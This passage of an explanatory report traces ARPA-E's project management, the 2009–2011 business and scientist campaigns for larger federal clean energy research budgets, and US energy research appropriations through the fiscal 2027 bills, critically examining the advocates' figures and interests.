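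Directors often change a project's plan. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the share with any change is probably higher because the database did not record new dates or targets for existing milestones. The average project gained half a year and $200,000. Milestones are therefore less strict than they sound. A new target makes sense if a team missed the old one but learned that another approach is better, but a director can also set a new target to keep a failing project going.

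A program director can end a stalled project quickly, according to *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* in Physics Today. Formally, the director recommends termination and the head of the agency decides. Early terminations were fairly rare. ARPA-E reported that it had ended 21 projects early by May 2015 because they missed milestones. The National Academies counted 25 early terminations among "440 completed projects", or 6 percent, but elsewhere in the same chapter they counted 234 completed projects, which would make the share 11 percent. The figure of 440 probably includes projects that were still running, since ARPA-E had started only 471 by the end of 2015.

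Stopping failing projects early makes risky projects cheaper. In the invented example, suppose each proposal costs $3 million and the team can tell after spending $1 million whether the idea will fail. If the agency stops every failure then, the expected cost falls from $3 million to $1.2 million for B, but only to $2 million for the safer A. The saving depends on recognizing failures early and acting on them. ARPA-E stopped at most about one project in nine early, so it either chose projects that seldom failed outright or let many weak ones run to the end.

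ARPA-E could also limit losses without ending a project. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) examined cuts and extensions as well as terminations. It found that staff often changed projects, especially their length, and reacted more to poor results than to good ones. Projects that had their budget or schedule cut produced less in the short term than uncut projects of a similar final size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make risky research funding more productive. The results fit that view because they suggest that staff cut the weaker projects. But the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work, and the comparison does not show whether the money did more good elsewhere.

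Because program directors serve short terms, projects often outlast the person who chose them. Seven in ten projects had at least one change of director. The National Academies found no sign that these changes did harm, and projects that had one were somewhat more likely to lead to a patent application.

These records end in 2015, so they cover only the agency's first years. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, still praised ARPA-E's "agile, active management practices" in March 2026 (AAU 2026), but its members receive ARPA-E awards and it gave no comparable data.

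### DARPA and the missing customer

The table compares ARPA-E and DARPA around 2017 with ordinary peer review.

| | Ordinary peer review | DARPA | ARPA-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of outside reviewers | Their scores largely decide | No peer review | Their scores and comments are advice |
| Who picks the projects | The agency, mostly by rank | Program managers | Program directors recommend, the head of the agency decides |
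| Role of staff after the award | Usually small | Active management | Active management, with reviews at least every quarter |
| Yearly budget | Varies | About $3 billion | About $280 million |
| Program managers or directors | Varies | Nearly 100 | About 15 |
| Main buyer of the results | Usually none | The Defense Department and its contractors | None |

DARPA's larger budget lets it fund more projects, support a whole set of related technologies for decades, and accept unsolicited ideas at any time. ARPA-E can usually pay for only one stage of the work, and a researcher whose idea fits no current program may have to wait up to three years for the next open call.

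In 2006, David Mowery stressed that DARPA had an advantage because it had a buyer in the military. That advantage has shrunk because, as the National Academies point out, the military is no longer the largest customer in many fields. But the Defense Department still wants many of DARPA's results, and DARPA has an office that helps move them into military use. The Department of Energy does not buy most of the batteries, solar panels or power electronics that ARPA-E pays people to invent.

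From about 2011 ARPA-E tried to fill this gap with "technology-to-market" advisers. Each project has one, usually someone with a technical degree and business experience, who helps the team plan how to sell its technology. The team must have this plan before it receives any money. Advisers also introduce teams to investors, companies and other government offices, and the agency holds a yearly meeting where teams show their work to possible backers. ARPA-E later added larger SCALEUP awards to help some technologies get closer to the market.

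Young companies, especially those that came out of university research, told the National Academies that the advice was useful, while companies that already knew how to develop and sell products said it added little. The National Academies worried that early-stage teams would spend time courting investors before they knew whether their idea worked, and suggested making the full plan optional. They considered it unreasonable to expect a technology to go from concept to market within a three-year project, so even a successful team usually needs someone else to pay for the next stage. An adviser can introduce the team to investors but cannot create the early demand that the Pentagon sometimes provides.

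## The campaign by business leaders and foundations for larger budgets, 2009–2011

The stimulus money that started ARPA-E was a one-time sum. Advocates of energy research wanted larger annual budgets, and in 2009 they hoped to pay for them through the climate bill before Congress, H.R. 2454. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold tradable permits for what they emitted, a system called cap and trade. The government could sell some of the permits and spend the proceeds on research.

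President Obama had called for a Clean Energy Technology Fund of $150 billion over ten years, which sales of emissions permits could pay for. The climate bill that the House passed on 26 June 2009, by 219 votes to 212, did not include such a fund. Three weeks later, 34 Nobel laureates wrote to Obama that the bill gave energy research less than a fifteenth of what he had proposed. They asked him to press Congress for close to $15 billion a year for research, development and demonstration. AIP's *Rep. Holt, Nobel Laureates Call for Clean Energy R&D Funding* (2009) reprints the letter, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Jumpstarting a Clean Energy Revolution* lists it under the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group.

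Burton Richter, a physicist who signed the letter, told reporters that energy cost the country about $1.5 trillion a year and that the fund would equal only 1 percent of that, according to the American Ceramic Society's *A 1 percent recommendation*. His comparison suggests that the country could afford the fund, but not that research needed that much money. The laureates also had an interest in the outcome. Most were physicists, and they complained that the bill had no dedicated money for the Department of Energy's Office of Science, a major funder of physics. Richter had run one of the department's laboratories.

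Henry Waxman, the bill's sponsor, promised on the House floor to work for more research money. But the Senate never passed a climate bill, so there were no permits to sell.

### Seven executives and their sponsors

By then a group of business leaders had taken up the cause. The American Energy Innovation Council started in January 2010, according to its chairman, Holliday (2010), in *Testimony for the House Committee on Science and Technology*. It had seven founding members:

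- Norman Augustine, who had led the 2005 National Academies committee
- Ursula Burns, chief executive of Xerox
- John Doerr, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins
- Bill Gates, chairman of Microsoft
- Charles Holliday, chairman of Bank of America and former head of DuPont, who had served on Augustine's committee
- Jeff Immelt, chief executive of General Electric
- Tim Solso, chief executive of the engine maker Cummins

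Holliday told the committee that the Bipartisan Policy Center and the ClimateWorks Foundation funded and staffed the council. Four former Senate majority leaders, two from each party, had founded the center in 2007. ClimateWorks supports policies around the world to fight climate change. The staff read dozens of reports and interviewed about a hundred experts, and a panel of twelve scientists, engineers and former officials advised them.

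The sponsors also organized the publicity. The Holmes Report's *A Business Plan for America's Energy Future*, a public relations case study, describes the work from the agency's side. ClimateWorks and the center held focus groups with Republicans and independents, who said they wanted to hear from top innovators and business leaders and wanted a name with "America", "Energy" and "Innovation" in it. The sponsors then hired Widmeyer Communications, which produced the name, the website, videos of all seven executives, and newspaper advertisements saying that America spends more on potato chips than on clean energy research. The case study credits the executives with the original idea, but the sponsors did much to shape the council, since they paid for it and tested its message on voters.

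On 10 June 2010 the council released its plan in Washington and took it to the White House and congressional leaders. A blog post, *President Obama Meets With Business Leaders on Energy* (2010), lists all seven members except Augustine as Obama's guests. Jason Grumet of the Bipartisan Policy Center and Hal Harvey of ClimateWorks also attended for the sponsors, which had helped to arrange the meeting. At the time, the BP oil spill was in the news and the Senate had not yet given up on a climate bill, according to Electricity Forum's *Obama to meet with Gates, GE's Immelt*.

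Bart Gordon, who still chaired the House science committee, welcomed the plan the same day. In the committee's *Gordon Comments on Report Released by the American Energy Innovation Council* (2010), he said the plan closely paralleled his bill to renew the America COMPETES Act. The House had passed that bill two weeks earlier, so the published plan cannot have caused the vote.

Several members stood to gain from the spending. General Electric made power equipment, and Cummins had developed cleaner engines with the help of the department's laboratories. Doerr's firm invested in young companies, and he called clean energy "the next great global industry". Gates was backing TerraPower, which was designing an advanced nuclear reactor, and in their plan the members asked for public money to build advanced reactors. The advisory panel included an executive of Alstom Power, a maker of power plant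 equipment, and professors whose universities competed for energy grants. These interests do not make the plan wrong, and people who build energy technology know a lot about what holds it back. But their support is weak evidence that the spending was worth its cost to taxpayers.

### The five recommendations

In *A Business Plan for America's Energy Future* (2010), the American Energy Innovation Council made five recommendations:

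1. Create an independent Energy Strategy Board to write a national energy plan and update it every three years.
2. Spend $16 billion a year on clean energy innovation, up from about $5 billion.
3. Create centers of excellence, each with $150 million to $250 million a year, so that researchers on one problem work close together. The department's new "innovation hubs" were getting about $25 million each.
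4. Give ARPA-E $1 billion a year.
5. Set up a New Energy Challenge Program to build the first full-size plants of technologies such as advanced reactors and coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide. Congress would give it $20 billion for ten years in a single appropriation.

The $16 billion also covers the other four recommendations. The council called this sum a minimum and wrote that the rest of the plan would matter little without it. The $1 billion for ARPA-E was the sum Augustine's committee had proposed in 2005.

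The plan would also have weakened Congress's control over the money. The strategy board would have had about fifteen members, including company executives, chosen by their peers "rather than the political process". It would have overseen the $20 billion program, with funding that Congress approved ten years in advance. The council wanted to keep legislators from steering projects to their own districts, which was a problem in energy research, but the same rules would have let people from the energy business direct public money with little supervision.

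### Where the $16 billion came from

The council built its total from a model budget, to be reached after five years. The amounts below are in billions of 2005 dollars.

| Item | 2010 | Model budget |
|---|---|---|
| Basic energy science | 1.47 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear fission and fusion | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.84 | 2.1 |
| Renewable energy | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| Fossil energy, including carbon capture | 0.58 | 1.3 |
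| Electricity grid and storage | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| ARPA-E | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Subtotal** | **4.77** | **12.0** |
| New Energy Challenge Program (large pilot plants) | none | 2.0 |
| Clean Energy Deployment Administration (a proposed public lender) | none | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **4.77** | **16.0** |

Existing kinds of program would have grown two and a half times under the council's plan, so the well-known claim that it wanted to triple research spending needs qualifying. A quarter of the $16 billion would have gone to two new bodies, one for demonstration and one to help finance the spread of new technology. The $16 billion is also in 2005 dollars, though the text of the plan doesn't say so. The budget table converts the president's $300 million request for ARPA-E for 2011 into $266 million. At that rate, $16 billion comes to about $18 billion in the prices of the day.

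According to the council, three other methods led to roughly the same total: comparing energy with other industries, comparing the United States with other countries, and adding up the projected costs of important technologies. The comparison with other countries is easy to check against the council's 2011 figures. AIP's *Council Calls for Action on Clean Energy Agenda* (2011) reports that the council put public spending on energy research and demonstration in 2008 at 0.11 percent of the economy in China and 0.03 percent in the United States. In a $14 trillion economy, the Chinese share would be about $15 billion. That is what matching China would have cost, but China itself may have been spending too much or too little.

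The plan also cites earlier studies that called for higher spending. Their recommendations ranged from doubling the budget to multiplying it by ten, as Nemet and Kammen proposed. Some of the recommendations applied to the whole world or to a group of large economies.

### The comparison with other industries

The council's most memorable evidence was the small share of sales that energy companies spend on research. The table compares the council's figures with later ones from *Energy Innovation FY 2021 Budget* (2020) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors public support for innovation.

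| Industry | Council, 2010 (percent of sales) | ITIF, 2020 (percent of sales) |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Aerospace and defense | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Computers and electronics | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| Cars | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Energy | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Energy comes last in both columns by a wide margin, so the basic finding holds. The other numbers are less reliable. The council's 2011 report put the drug industry at 20.5 percent, and the 2010 chart's sources include the industry's own trade association, which has reason to make drug research look costly.

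The ratio also makes energy companies look worse than they are. Much of their revenue comes from selling fuel. If the price of oil doubles, an oil company's sales may nearly double while its research spending stays the same, so its research share falls by almost half. Companies that statisticians usually count in other industries, such as makers of turbines, engines and cars, also do much of the research on energy technology. Two of these companies, General Electric and Cummins, had seats on the council.

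A larger problem is that these shares measure company spending, and the council used them to argue for public spending. Its proposed $16 billion would have been about 1.5 percent of US energy sales. Matching the car industry's share would take about $26 billion a year, and matching the drug industry's would take about $200 billion, which nobody proposed. The comparison supports a larger budget but not a specific amount.

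Doerr compared energy research with medical research, but he measured the two differently. He wrote that the country spent about half a percent of its $1 trillion energy economy on energy research, and nearly 8 percent of the "national health budget" on medical research. That 8 percent is $30 billion divided by one line of the federal budget, $386 billion for health, which leaves out Medicare and all private spending. Adding Medicare alone lowers it to about 3.5 percent. Measured the same way as medical research, energy research equaled about half of the federal energy budget. The country did spend far less on energy research, about $5 billion, than on medical research ($30 billion) or defense research (more than $80 billion).

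### Two more reports in late 2010

In October 2010 scholars at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the center-left Brookings Institution and the Breakthrough Institute in California asked for more money than the council had requested. *Post-Partisan Power*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of their joint report, calls for $25 billion a year, up from about $4 billion. The money would support research, regional centers linking universities with companies, and military purchases of new energy technology. Subsidies would go only to technologies whose costs were falling.

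The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) followed in November 2010 with *Accelerating the Pace of Change in Energy Technologies*, which recommended $16 billion a year including deployment, of which $12 billion was for research, development and demonstration. Both figures also appear in the business leaders' plan.

| Campaign | Who was behind it | Sum per year | What the sum covers | Proposed source of money |
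|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates' letter, July 2009 | Federation of American Scientists | $15 billion | Research, development and demonstration | Sale of emission permits |
| American Energy Innovation Council, June 2010 | ClimateWorks, Bipartisan Policy Center | $16 billion | Research, demonstration and help with deployment | Permits, energy charges or cuts in fossil fuel subsidies |
| *Post-Partisan Power*, October 2010 | American Enterprise Institute, Brookings, Breakthrough Institute | $25 billion | Research, regional centers and military purchases | Subsidy cuts, oil royalties, surcharges or a very low carbon price |
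| President's science advisers, November 2010 | The White House | $16 billion | Research, demonstration and deployment | $10 billion from new revenue, the rest from the existing budget |

Three of the four sums are within $1 billion of each other, but the groups did not reach them independently. The laureates took their figure from Obama, and the business leaders cited the laureates. A September 2010 presentation by PCAST lists Ernest Moniz and Maxine Savitz as co-chairs of its energy working group. Savitz had chaired the business leaders' advisory panel, and Moniz had sat on it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *PCAST* presented the new report as consistent with the council's recommendations but did not mention the overlap.

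This also makes it hard to judge the council's influence on the administration. The Holmes Report case study counts Energy Secretary Steven Chu's 29 November speech calling for $16 billion a year as a success. But Chu had asked the science advisers for their report in the fall of 2009, before the business council existed, and $16 billion was their figure too. He did borrow Augustine's comparison of cutting research in hard times to lightening an overloaded aircraft by removing an engine. That suggests the executives gave Chu better arguments for a policy he already supported.

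### Research or regulation

*Post-Partisan Power* set off a dispute by arguing that carbon pricing and clean energy mandates would not deliver the innovation the country needed. It proposed making clean energy cheap instead. *Brookings embraces American Enterprise Institute's climate head fake*, published on the liberal website ThinkProgress, replied that a research program without a carbon price or clean energy standards was not a climate policy.

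The critics' main argument was that owners of existing coal plants, having already paid to build them, have no reason to close them until a new source of power costs less than the plants' running costs alone. ThinkProgress saw no possibility that research could make new power that cheap. It also quoted the head of the International Energy Agency, who had said that each year of delay added $500 billion to the energy investment the world would need by 2030. Conservatives had used talk of future technology to delay regulation before. In 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz had advised them to stress voluntary innovation over government intervention.

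Advocates of research answered that the carbon price Congress might accept would be too low to produce new technology. Michael Greenstone, an economist who had worked in the Obama White House and supported the Senate bill, expected companies to respond by switching to natural gas or insulating their buildings. Such changes would do nothing about growing emissions in China and India, which needed clean energy that could compete with coal on price. Michael Shellenberger, president of the Breakthrough Institute, said, "We didn't tax typewriters to get the computer." Both men's views appear in a New York Times column by David Leonhardt that ThinkProgress reprinted.

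They also thought cheap technology would be easier to sell politically. Polls regularly found that 65 to 90 percent of Americans supported making clean energy cheaper, according to the Breakthrough Institute, while higher prices for dirty energy were unpopular. Cheaper technology can also make a carbon price easier to pass. Suppose an existing coal plant costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour to run and emits a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while a new solar plant costs 10 cents. Solar power becomes cheaper only if the carbon price exceeds $70 a ton. If research brings the cost of solar down to 5 cents, a carbon price just above $20 a ton is enough, and more legislators might vote for that. But until a carbon price passes, the coal plant keeps running, as the critics feared.

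The business leaders wanted larger research budgets, but their plan also says the country "cannot succeed" without policies that create a lasting market for clean energy, such as a carbon price, performance standards or a required share of renewable power. Some of their best examples support the critics. They credited rules requiring renewable power with creating the market that brought the cost of wind power down from 40 cents to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Holliday recalled that DuPont had found substitutes for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after an international treaty set a deadline. Solso praised strict emission standards, which Cummins had met three years early with help from federal laboratories.

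The critics' claim about coal turned out to be too strong, because new wind and solar plants can now generate electricity for less than many existing coal plants. This does not prove that research alone would have been enough, because governments in several countries also subsidized or required the use of wind and solar power on a huge scale, and manufacturers' costs fell as they produced more.

The critics were right about the politics in the short run. ThinkProgress predicted that a large research program would have no better chance in Congress than cap and trade. Leonhardt asked Steven Hayward, the American Enterprise Institute's co-author of the joint report, whether Republican leaders might support more research spending, and Hayward said probably not in the near future. When the conservative Heritage Foundation later attacked the proposal, the Breakthrough Institute replied, but Discover's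 *The Energy Wonk Fight Is Missing a Key Player* complained that the American Enterprise Institute had not. HuffPost's *How Energy Reform Can Break the Partisan Stalemate* recounts that a Washington Post editorial still suggested energy research as common ground for the two parties after Republicans won the House in November 2010.

### The 2011 report and Solyndra

A year after its first report, the American Energy Innovation Council admitted that its recommendations "remain largely unfulfilled". Its second report, *Catalyzing American Ingenuity*, came out in mid-September 2011 and was more modest. The executives still wanted to triple spending, but now over a decade. They asked for at least $300 million a year for ARPA-E instead of $1 billion. They also called for a government review of energy policy every four years, which the science advisers had proposed, instead of the independent strategy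 board.

Much of the report answered three objections. One was that the government should leave energy research to the private sector. The council replied by citing two market failures that economists recognize, knowledge spillovers and unpriced pollution. Others doubted that the government could spend the money well, so the council offered ARPA-E as a model for the rest of the department, calling it efficient and results-oriented "by nearly all accounts". The agency's first projects were less than two years old, so this was a judgment about its management. The president's science advisers had been more careful, praising the agency's hiring and contracting but saying that the ultimate success of its research was unknown.

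The third objection was that the government had no money. The council answered with five possible sources:

- part of the royalties that companies pay on domestic energy production
- money from reformed energy subsidies
- a small charge on electricity sales
- fees on other forms of energy or on pollution
- savings within the Department of Energy

The council wanted the money to come from the energy sector and to be independent of the yearly appropriations process. It estimated that the extra $11 billion a year would add about 1 percent to the nation's energy bill. But the executives declined to recommend a particular source. This avoided a quarrel with the oil companies or the utilities, but it left Congress to decide who would pay. Leonhardt had already called the missing money the weakest point in the case for research.

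Solyndra, a California maker of solar panels, had filed for bankruptcy earlier that month, after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee. Breaking Energy reported that critics were using the failure to argue that the government should leave clean energy to the free market. The loan was for a factory rather than research, so the bankruptcy had little bearing on ARPA-E or laboratory grants. It was more relevant to the council's proposals to finance large first-of-a-kind plants and help new technologies reach the market, which made up $4 billion of the $16 billion. The second report again called for a public lender for such projects.

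Solyndra's bankruptcy made the council's case harder to argue, but the pressure to cut budgets had started earlier. In July 2011, before the company failed, the House passed a bill with only $180 million for ARPA-E in fiscal year 2012. A Senate committee later proposed $250 million, also below the council's minimum. MIT Technology Review's *U.S. Commitment to Energy Research Still Insufficient, Say Business Leaders* reported that in 2015 the council republished several of its 2010 recommendations because so little had changed.

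## Federal clean energy research budgets after the campaign, 2011–2026

The American Energy Innovation Council first asked for $16 billion a year in federal energy research funding in 2010. When it repeated the request in 2015, the government was spending less than it had in 2010. MIT Technology Review put the Department of Energy's research funding at $6 billion a year in 2009 and 2010 and about $5 billion a year after that, in 2014 dollars. The council's members blamed the yearly budget process. They wrote that good decisions about research required "a stable and dedicated funding regime" and that only the federal government could realistically pay for energy research and large demonstration plants.

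### Spending beside the target

The table shows published totals converted to 2026 dollars, assuming that prices have risen about 60 percent since 2005 and about 35 percent since the mid-2010s. The rows do not all count the same programs.

| Fiscal year | Published figure | In 2026 dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 and 2010 | $6 billion a year (2014 dollars) | about $8 billion | Energy research at the department, without the stimulus; demonstration not listed separately |
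| 2011 to 2014 | about $5 billion a year (2014 dollars) | about $7 billion | The same |
| 2016 | $6.4 billion | about $9 billion | Research and demonstration, probably at several departments |
| 2026, narrow count | $6.2 billion | $6.2 billion | ARPA-E and the department's offices for particular energy technologies, with demonstration and some grants that are not research |
| 2026, broad count | $16.6 billion | $16.6 billion | All the department's energy programs, including the whole Office of Science |
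| The council's target | $16 billion (2005 dollars) | about $26 billion | Research, demonstration and help with deployment |

The 2016 figure of $6.4 billion comes from the American Energy Innovation Council's *The Power of Innovation* (2017). Spending probably rose less between 2014 and 2016 than the table suggests. The Obama administration used the same figure as its baseline for an international research pledge, and that baseline included research at other departments.

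For 2026 the narrow count is too low, because it leaves out basic energy science and fusion, which the council had included. The broad count, from Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*, is far too high, because it includes particle physics and grants to insulate homes. It is close to the council's target of $16 billion, but that target was in 2005 dollars. A comparable total for 2026 lies between the two counts, so the government did not reach the target on any definition. It also fell short of the $12 billion, about $19 billion in 2026 dollars, that the council wanted excluding its two proposed new bodies for demonstration and deployment.

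Congress also gave the department one-time funding of about $35 billion in the 2009 stimulus law and more than $60 billion in the 2021 infrastructure law, not adjusted for inflation. Most of this money paid for things other than research, such as demonstration plants, power grids and home insulation. The table excludes both sums, except for about $1.5 billion that Congress moved from the infrastructure law into the 2026 budget.

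### The council's reports of 2017 and 2020

In 2017 the council again asked for $16 billion a year, $1 billion of it for ARPA-E, and for a $20 billion program to build pilot plants. The original $16 billion was in 2005 dollars, but the council no longer adjusted it for inflation, so the request had shrunk by almost a fifth in real terms. The council described the $16 billion as 1.6 percent of US energy sales, which is correct only if the sum is in dollars of about 2016.

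The 2017 report also contains an arithmetic error. The council said federal spending on energy research and demonstration had risen from 0.044 percent of the nation's energy bill in 2010 to just over 0.06 percent in 2016. The dollar amounts in its footnotes give shares of 0.44 and 0.64 percent, ten times as high. The share rose partly because cheaper fuel had cut the energy bill from $1.17 trillion to about $1 trillion. The council also said energy's share of federal research had fallen from 14.4 percent in 1987 to 5.3 percent in 2017, but these figures leave out defense research.

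In 2010 none of the council's members ran an electric utility, but in 2017 three of the ten came from utilities (Southern Company, Dominion, and Pacific Gas and Electric). Others ran General Atomics, which works on nuclear technology, and the US branch of Air Liquide, which sells hydrogen. These companies stood to gain more directly from public money for new plants than most of the founders' companies did.

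Three years later, the American Energy Innovation Council (2020) wrote that public funding was still "far off-track" from the level it had recommended. The department's research budget had grown considerably in fiscal year 2018 but more slowly in 2019. The council still wanted to triple the budget, though its nine recommendations for 2020 included no figure for the total budget. It said the extra money should go to demonstration and deployment projects, because support for early research was no longer enough.

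The 2020 report is inconsistent on this point. In a later passage on long-range demonstration, the council doubted that the federal government was the best body to replace private funding and preferred to leave such projects to companies that know the market. It suggested that the government pay a larger share of slow, risky development work inside companies, such as testing metals for future reactors, which may take decades. It also noted that companies provided most of the world's energy research funding, which is hard to reconcile with its 2015 claim that federal funding was the only viable source.

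### Mission Innovation

The $6.4 billion baseline comes from the Mission Innovation pledge. Twenty governments, including those of the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, launched it on 30 November 2015 at the United Nations climate conference in Paris. Each promised to double its spending on clean energy research within five years, and others joined later.

Bill Gates announced a parallel promise by private investors the same day. Governments were to pay for more early research, and his group, the Breakthrough Energy Coalition, said it would invest patiently in young companies that turned some of the results into products. In 2017 the American Energy Innovation Council cited the governments' pledge and the private commitments as signs of progress abroad.

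To meet its Mission Innovation pledge to double its clean energy research budget in five years, the United States would have had to increase spending by about 15 percent a year, reaching $12.8 billion by fiscal year 2021. Federal energy research spending grew by only 12 percent from 2017 to 2018, and that pace did not last. In 2020 the council wrote that appropriations had "consistently fallen short" of such pledges, including Mission Innovation, which it misdescribed as a promise about federal science agencies in general.

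Other countries' progress is harder to measure. According to the 2020 report, government spending on energy research worldwide grew by about 4 percent from 2017 to 2018, mostly in China and the United States. At that rate, spending would take almost 18 years to double. The figure includes fossil fuel research and countries outside the pledge, so some members may have done much better. But the members included the largest spenders, so world spending would have grown much faster if most of them had been on course to double theirs.

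Each government also chose its own baseline and decided which research counted as clean. Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on solar research and $100 million on nuclear research. Five years later it spends $200 million on solar and the same as before on nuclear. It has met the pledge to double its budget if it counts only solar, but not if it counts both, because the total has risen by only half. Choosing a base year with unusually low spending also makes doubling easier.

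Official statistics have the same problem. The figures for China that the council took from the International Energy Agency include research by state-owned companies, which other countries might count as private. For these reasons, a government's own claim to have met the pledge is weak evidence of how much new research it paid for.

### The infrastructure money and the 2026 budget

The infrastructure law of 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the Department of Energy far more than Mission Innovation would have required, but mostly for building things. *Is DOE Open for Business?* (2026), by the EFI Foundation, a research group that tracks the department's energy programs, reports that the Biden administration struggled to spend the money, partly because it had too few staff. Little of the rest went out in 2025, President Trump's first year back in office. In the first quarter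 of 2026, the department announced 42 percent more funding than in all of 2025, though it may not have paid out that money yet.

The Trump administration also changed how the department spent its annual research budget. Holt and Normand (2025) found in the Congressional Research Service report *Energy and Water Development* that the department planned to spend $108 million on wind, solar and hydrogen research in fiscal year 2025, down from $625 million the year before. The administration requested no money for this research for 2026. Total "energy research" funding is therefore a less useful measure of support for clean energy than it used to be, because most of what remains can go to nuclear power, fossil fuels and minerals.

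Congress rejected most of the cuts the administration requested for 2026. The Senate passed the spending bill with 82 votes, and Trump signed it on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The table shows figures in millions of dollars from the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It excludes the Office of Science but includes demonstration projects and some non-research grants.

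| Office | 2025 law | 2026 request | 2026 law | Part of the 2026 sum that is older money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and renewables | 3,460 | 888 | 3,100 | 1,150 |
| Nuclear | 1,685 | 1,210 | 1,785 | 100 |
| Fossil energy | 865 | 595 | 720 | 140 |
| Electricity grid | 340 | 208 | 260 | 0 |
| ARPA-E and smaller offices | 529 | 215 | 350 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6,879** | **3,116** | **6,215** | **1,390** |

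These offices received twice what the president had requested but 10 percent less than in 2025. The total included $1.39 billion left over from the infrastructure law. New money fell by about 30 percent, to $4.8 billion. Congress can use the leftover money only once, so later budgets will need more new money to stay level.

The law moved $5.16 billion of infrastructure money. Programs to capture carbon dioxide from smokestacks or the air, and to transport it, lost about $3.5 billion. The nuclear office received the largest share, $3.1 billion, to help build advanced and small reactors.

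This weakens the council's case for funding its demonstration program ten years in advance. The infrastructure law also funded demonstration plants several years ahead, but a later Congress redirected part of the money. By then the administration had closed the office that ran many of these projects. Only money that the department has committed to a project is reasonably safe, and the administration may still try to cancel the award. Negotiators told the department in the report accompanying the 2026 law not to end awards merely because priorities had changed, but they dropped the Senate's proposal to put such limits in the law.

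### The bills for fiscal year 2027

Trump sent Congress his fiscal 2027 budget request on 3 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq describes the request as a restructuring of the Department of Energy's mission. The office that replaced the one for efficiency and renewables would get $1.12 billion, about 40 percent less than in 2026, and wind and solar research would be nearly eliminated. Funding for work on advanced mining and mineral production would more than quadruple, to $364 million. According to Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the administration again proposed to cancel $15.2 billion of infrastructure money.

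The Office of Science would fall from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. Most of the drop reflects the administration's proposed transfer of $1.2 billion to a new office for artificial intelligence and quantum computing. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows that the House bill would give the new office nothing and the Office of Science $8.53 billion. That is $275 million more than the Office of Science's new funding in 2026, but only $125 million more than its 2026 total including leftover infrastructure money. The House bill would also give nuclear energy $1.8 billion and the renewables office's successor $1.85 billion, according to the University of Washington's *House Releases Energy-Water Appropriations Bill*.

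According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, all energy programs would receive $15.7 billion under the House bill, down from $16.6 billion in 2026. New funding would rise slightly, from $15.1 billion to $15.5 billion, but much less money would be left over from earlier laws.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version on 12 November. It would give the whole department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, compared with $50.4 billion in the House bill. The totals are a poor guide to energy research funding, because the department also maintains nuclear weapons and cleans up old weapons sites, and the Senate version would spend more on both than the House bill.

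Neither chamber had passed its energy spending bill by late November. The House had passed three of the twelve yearly spending bills, for agriculture, military construction and foreign affairs, and the Senate had passed none, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). The department therefore entered December 2026 on a stopgap law that keeps spending near 2026 levels until 11 December. The law firm Akin notes in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) that Democrats will control Congress from January. Some of them want another short extension so that they can write the final bills, though those bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

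### Why budgets rose when they did

Much of the growth came when Congress had more money to spend overall. Congress passed the 2009 stimulus in response to a recession, and in 2018 and 2019 it raised the legal caps on yearly spending. The American Energy Innovation Council itself credited that deal for the 2019 increase in applied research across the government. But looser budgets do not explain why energy research grew faster than other fields. Federal commitments for all research grew by 2.7 percent from 2017 to 2018, while energy research spending grew by 12 percent. The two figures come from different data, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that legislators favored energy.

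Competition with China is one possible reason. The council wrote in 2020 that the danger of losing the race alarmed politicians in both parties. Representative Chuck Fleischmann, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee for energy spending, was still using the argument in 2026. In *Fleischmann Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 9022*, he defended the 2027 bill partly as a way to reduce reliance on China for critical minerals. But in the same period, the administration cut research on solar power and electric vehicles, two industries in which China is especially strong. Fear of China seems to have less effect on how much Congress and the president spend than on which research they want.

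Individual legislators probably influence research budgets more than the president's requests suggest. In 2026 members of both parties on the spending committees protected programs the White House wanted to cut. Many members have a local reason to do so. Fleischmann's district in Tennessee includes Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the 2027 House bill would raise spending on science and nuclear energy, the laboratory's main fields. Such members may defend research budgets even without a campaign by business leaders, although a report signed by well-known executives can help them persuade colleagues.

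The timing offers little evidence that the council's campaign raised the total. Spending fell after the 2010 report and was still low in 2015. It grew quickly in 2018, just after Congress had allowed more spending of all kinds. Advocacy may still have prevented deeper cuts, but changes in the total cannot show this. The council's reports were also only part of the effort, since the Bipartisan Policy Center, which hosts the council, has a sister organization that lobbies for specific laws.

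Advocates may have had more influence on what Congress paid for. The 2021 infrastructure law financed large demonstration plants, as the council had proposed since 2010, and demonstration was the main theme of the 2020 report. But the president's science advisers and others had recommended similar spending, and companies that hoped to build the plants also had reasons to ask for it.

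## ARPA-E's own budget and the attempts to abolish it, 2009–2026

ARPA-E has never received half of the $1 billion a year that the National Academies committee proposed in 2005 and the American Energy Innovation Council requested in 2010. Congress gave it the most in fiscal year 2023, $470 million. President Trump has proposed abolishing or shrinking the agency in every budget request of both his terms.

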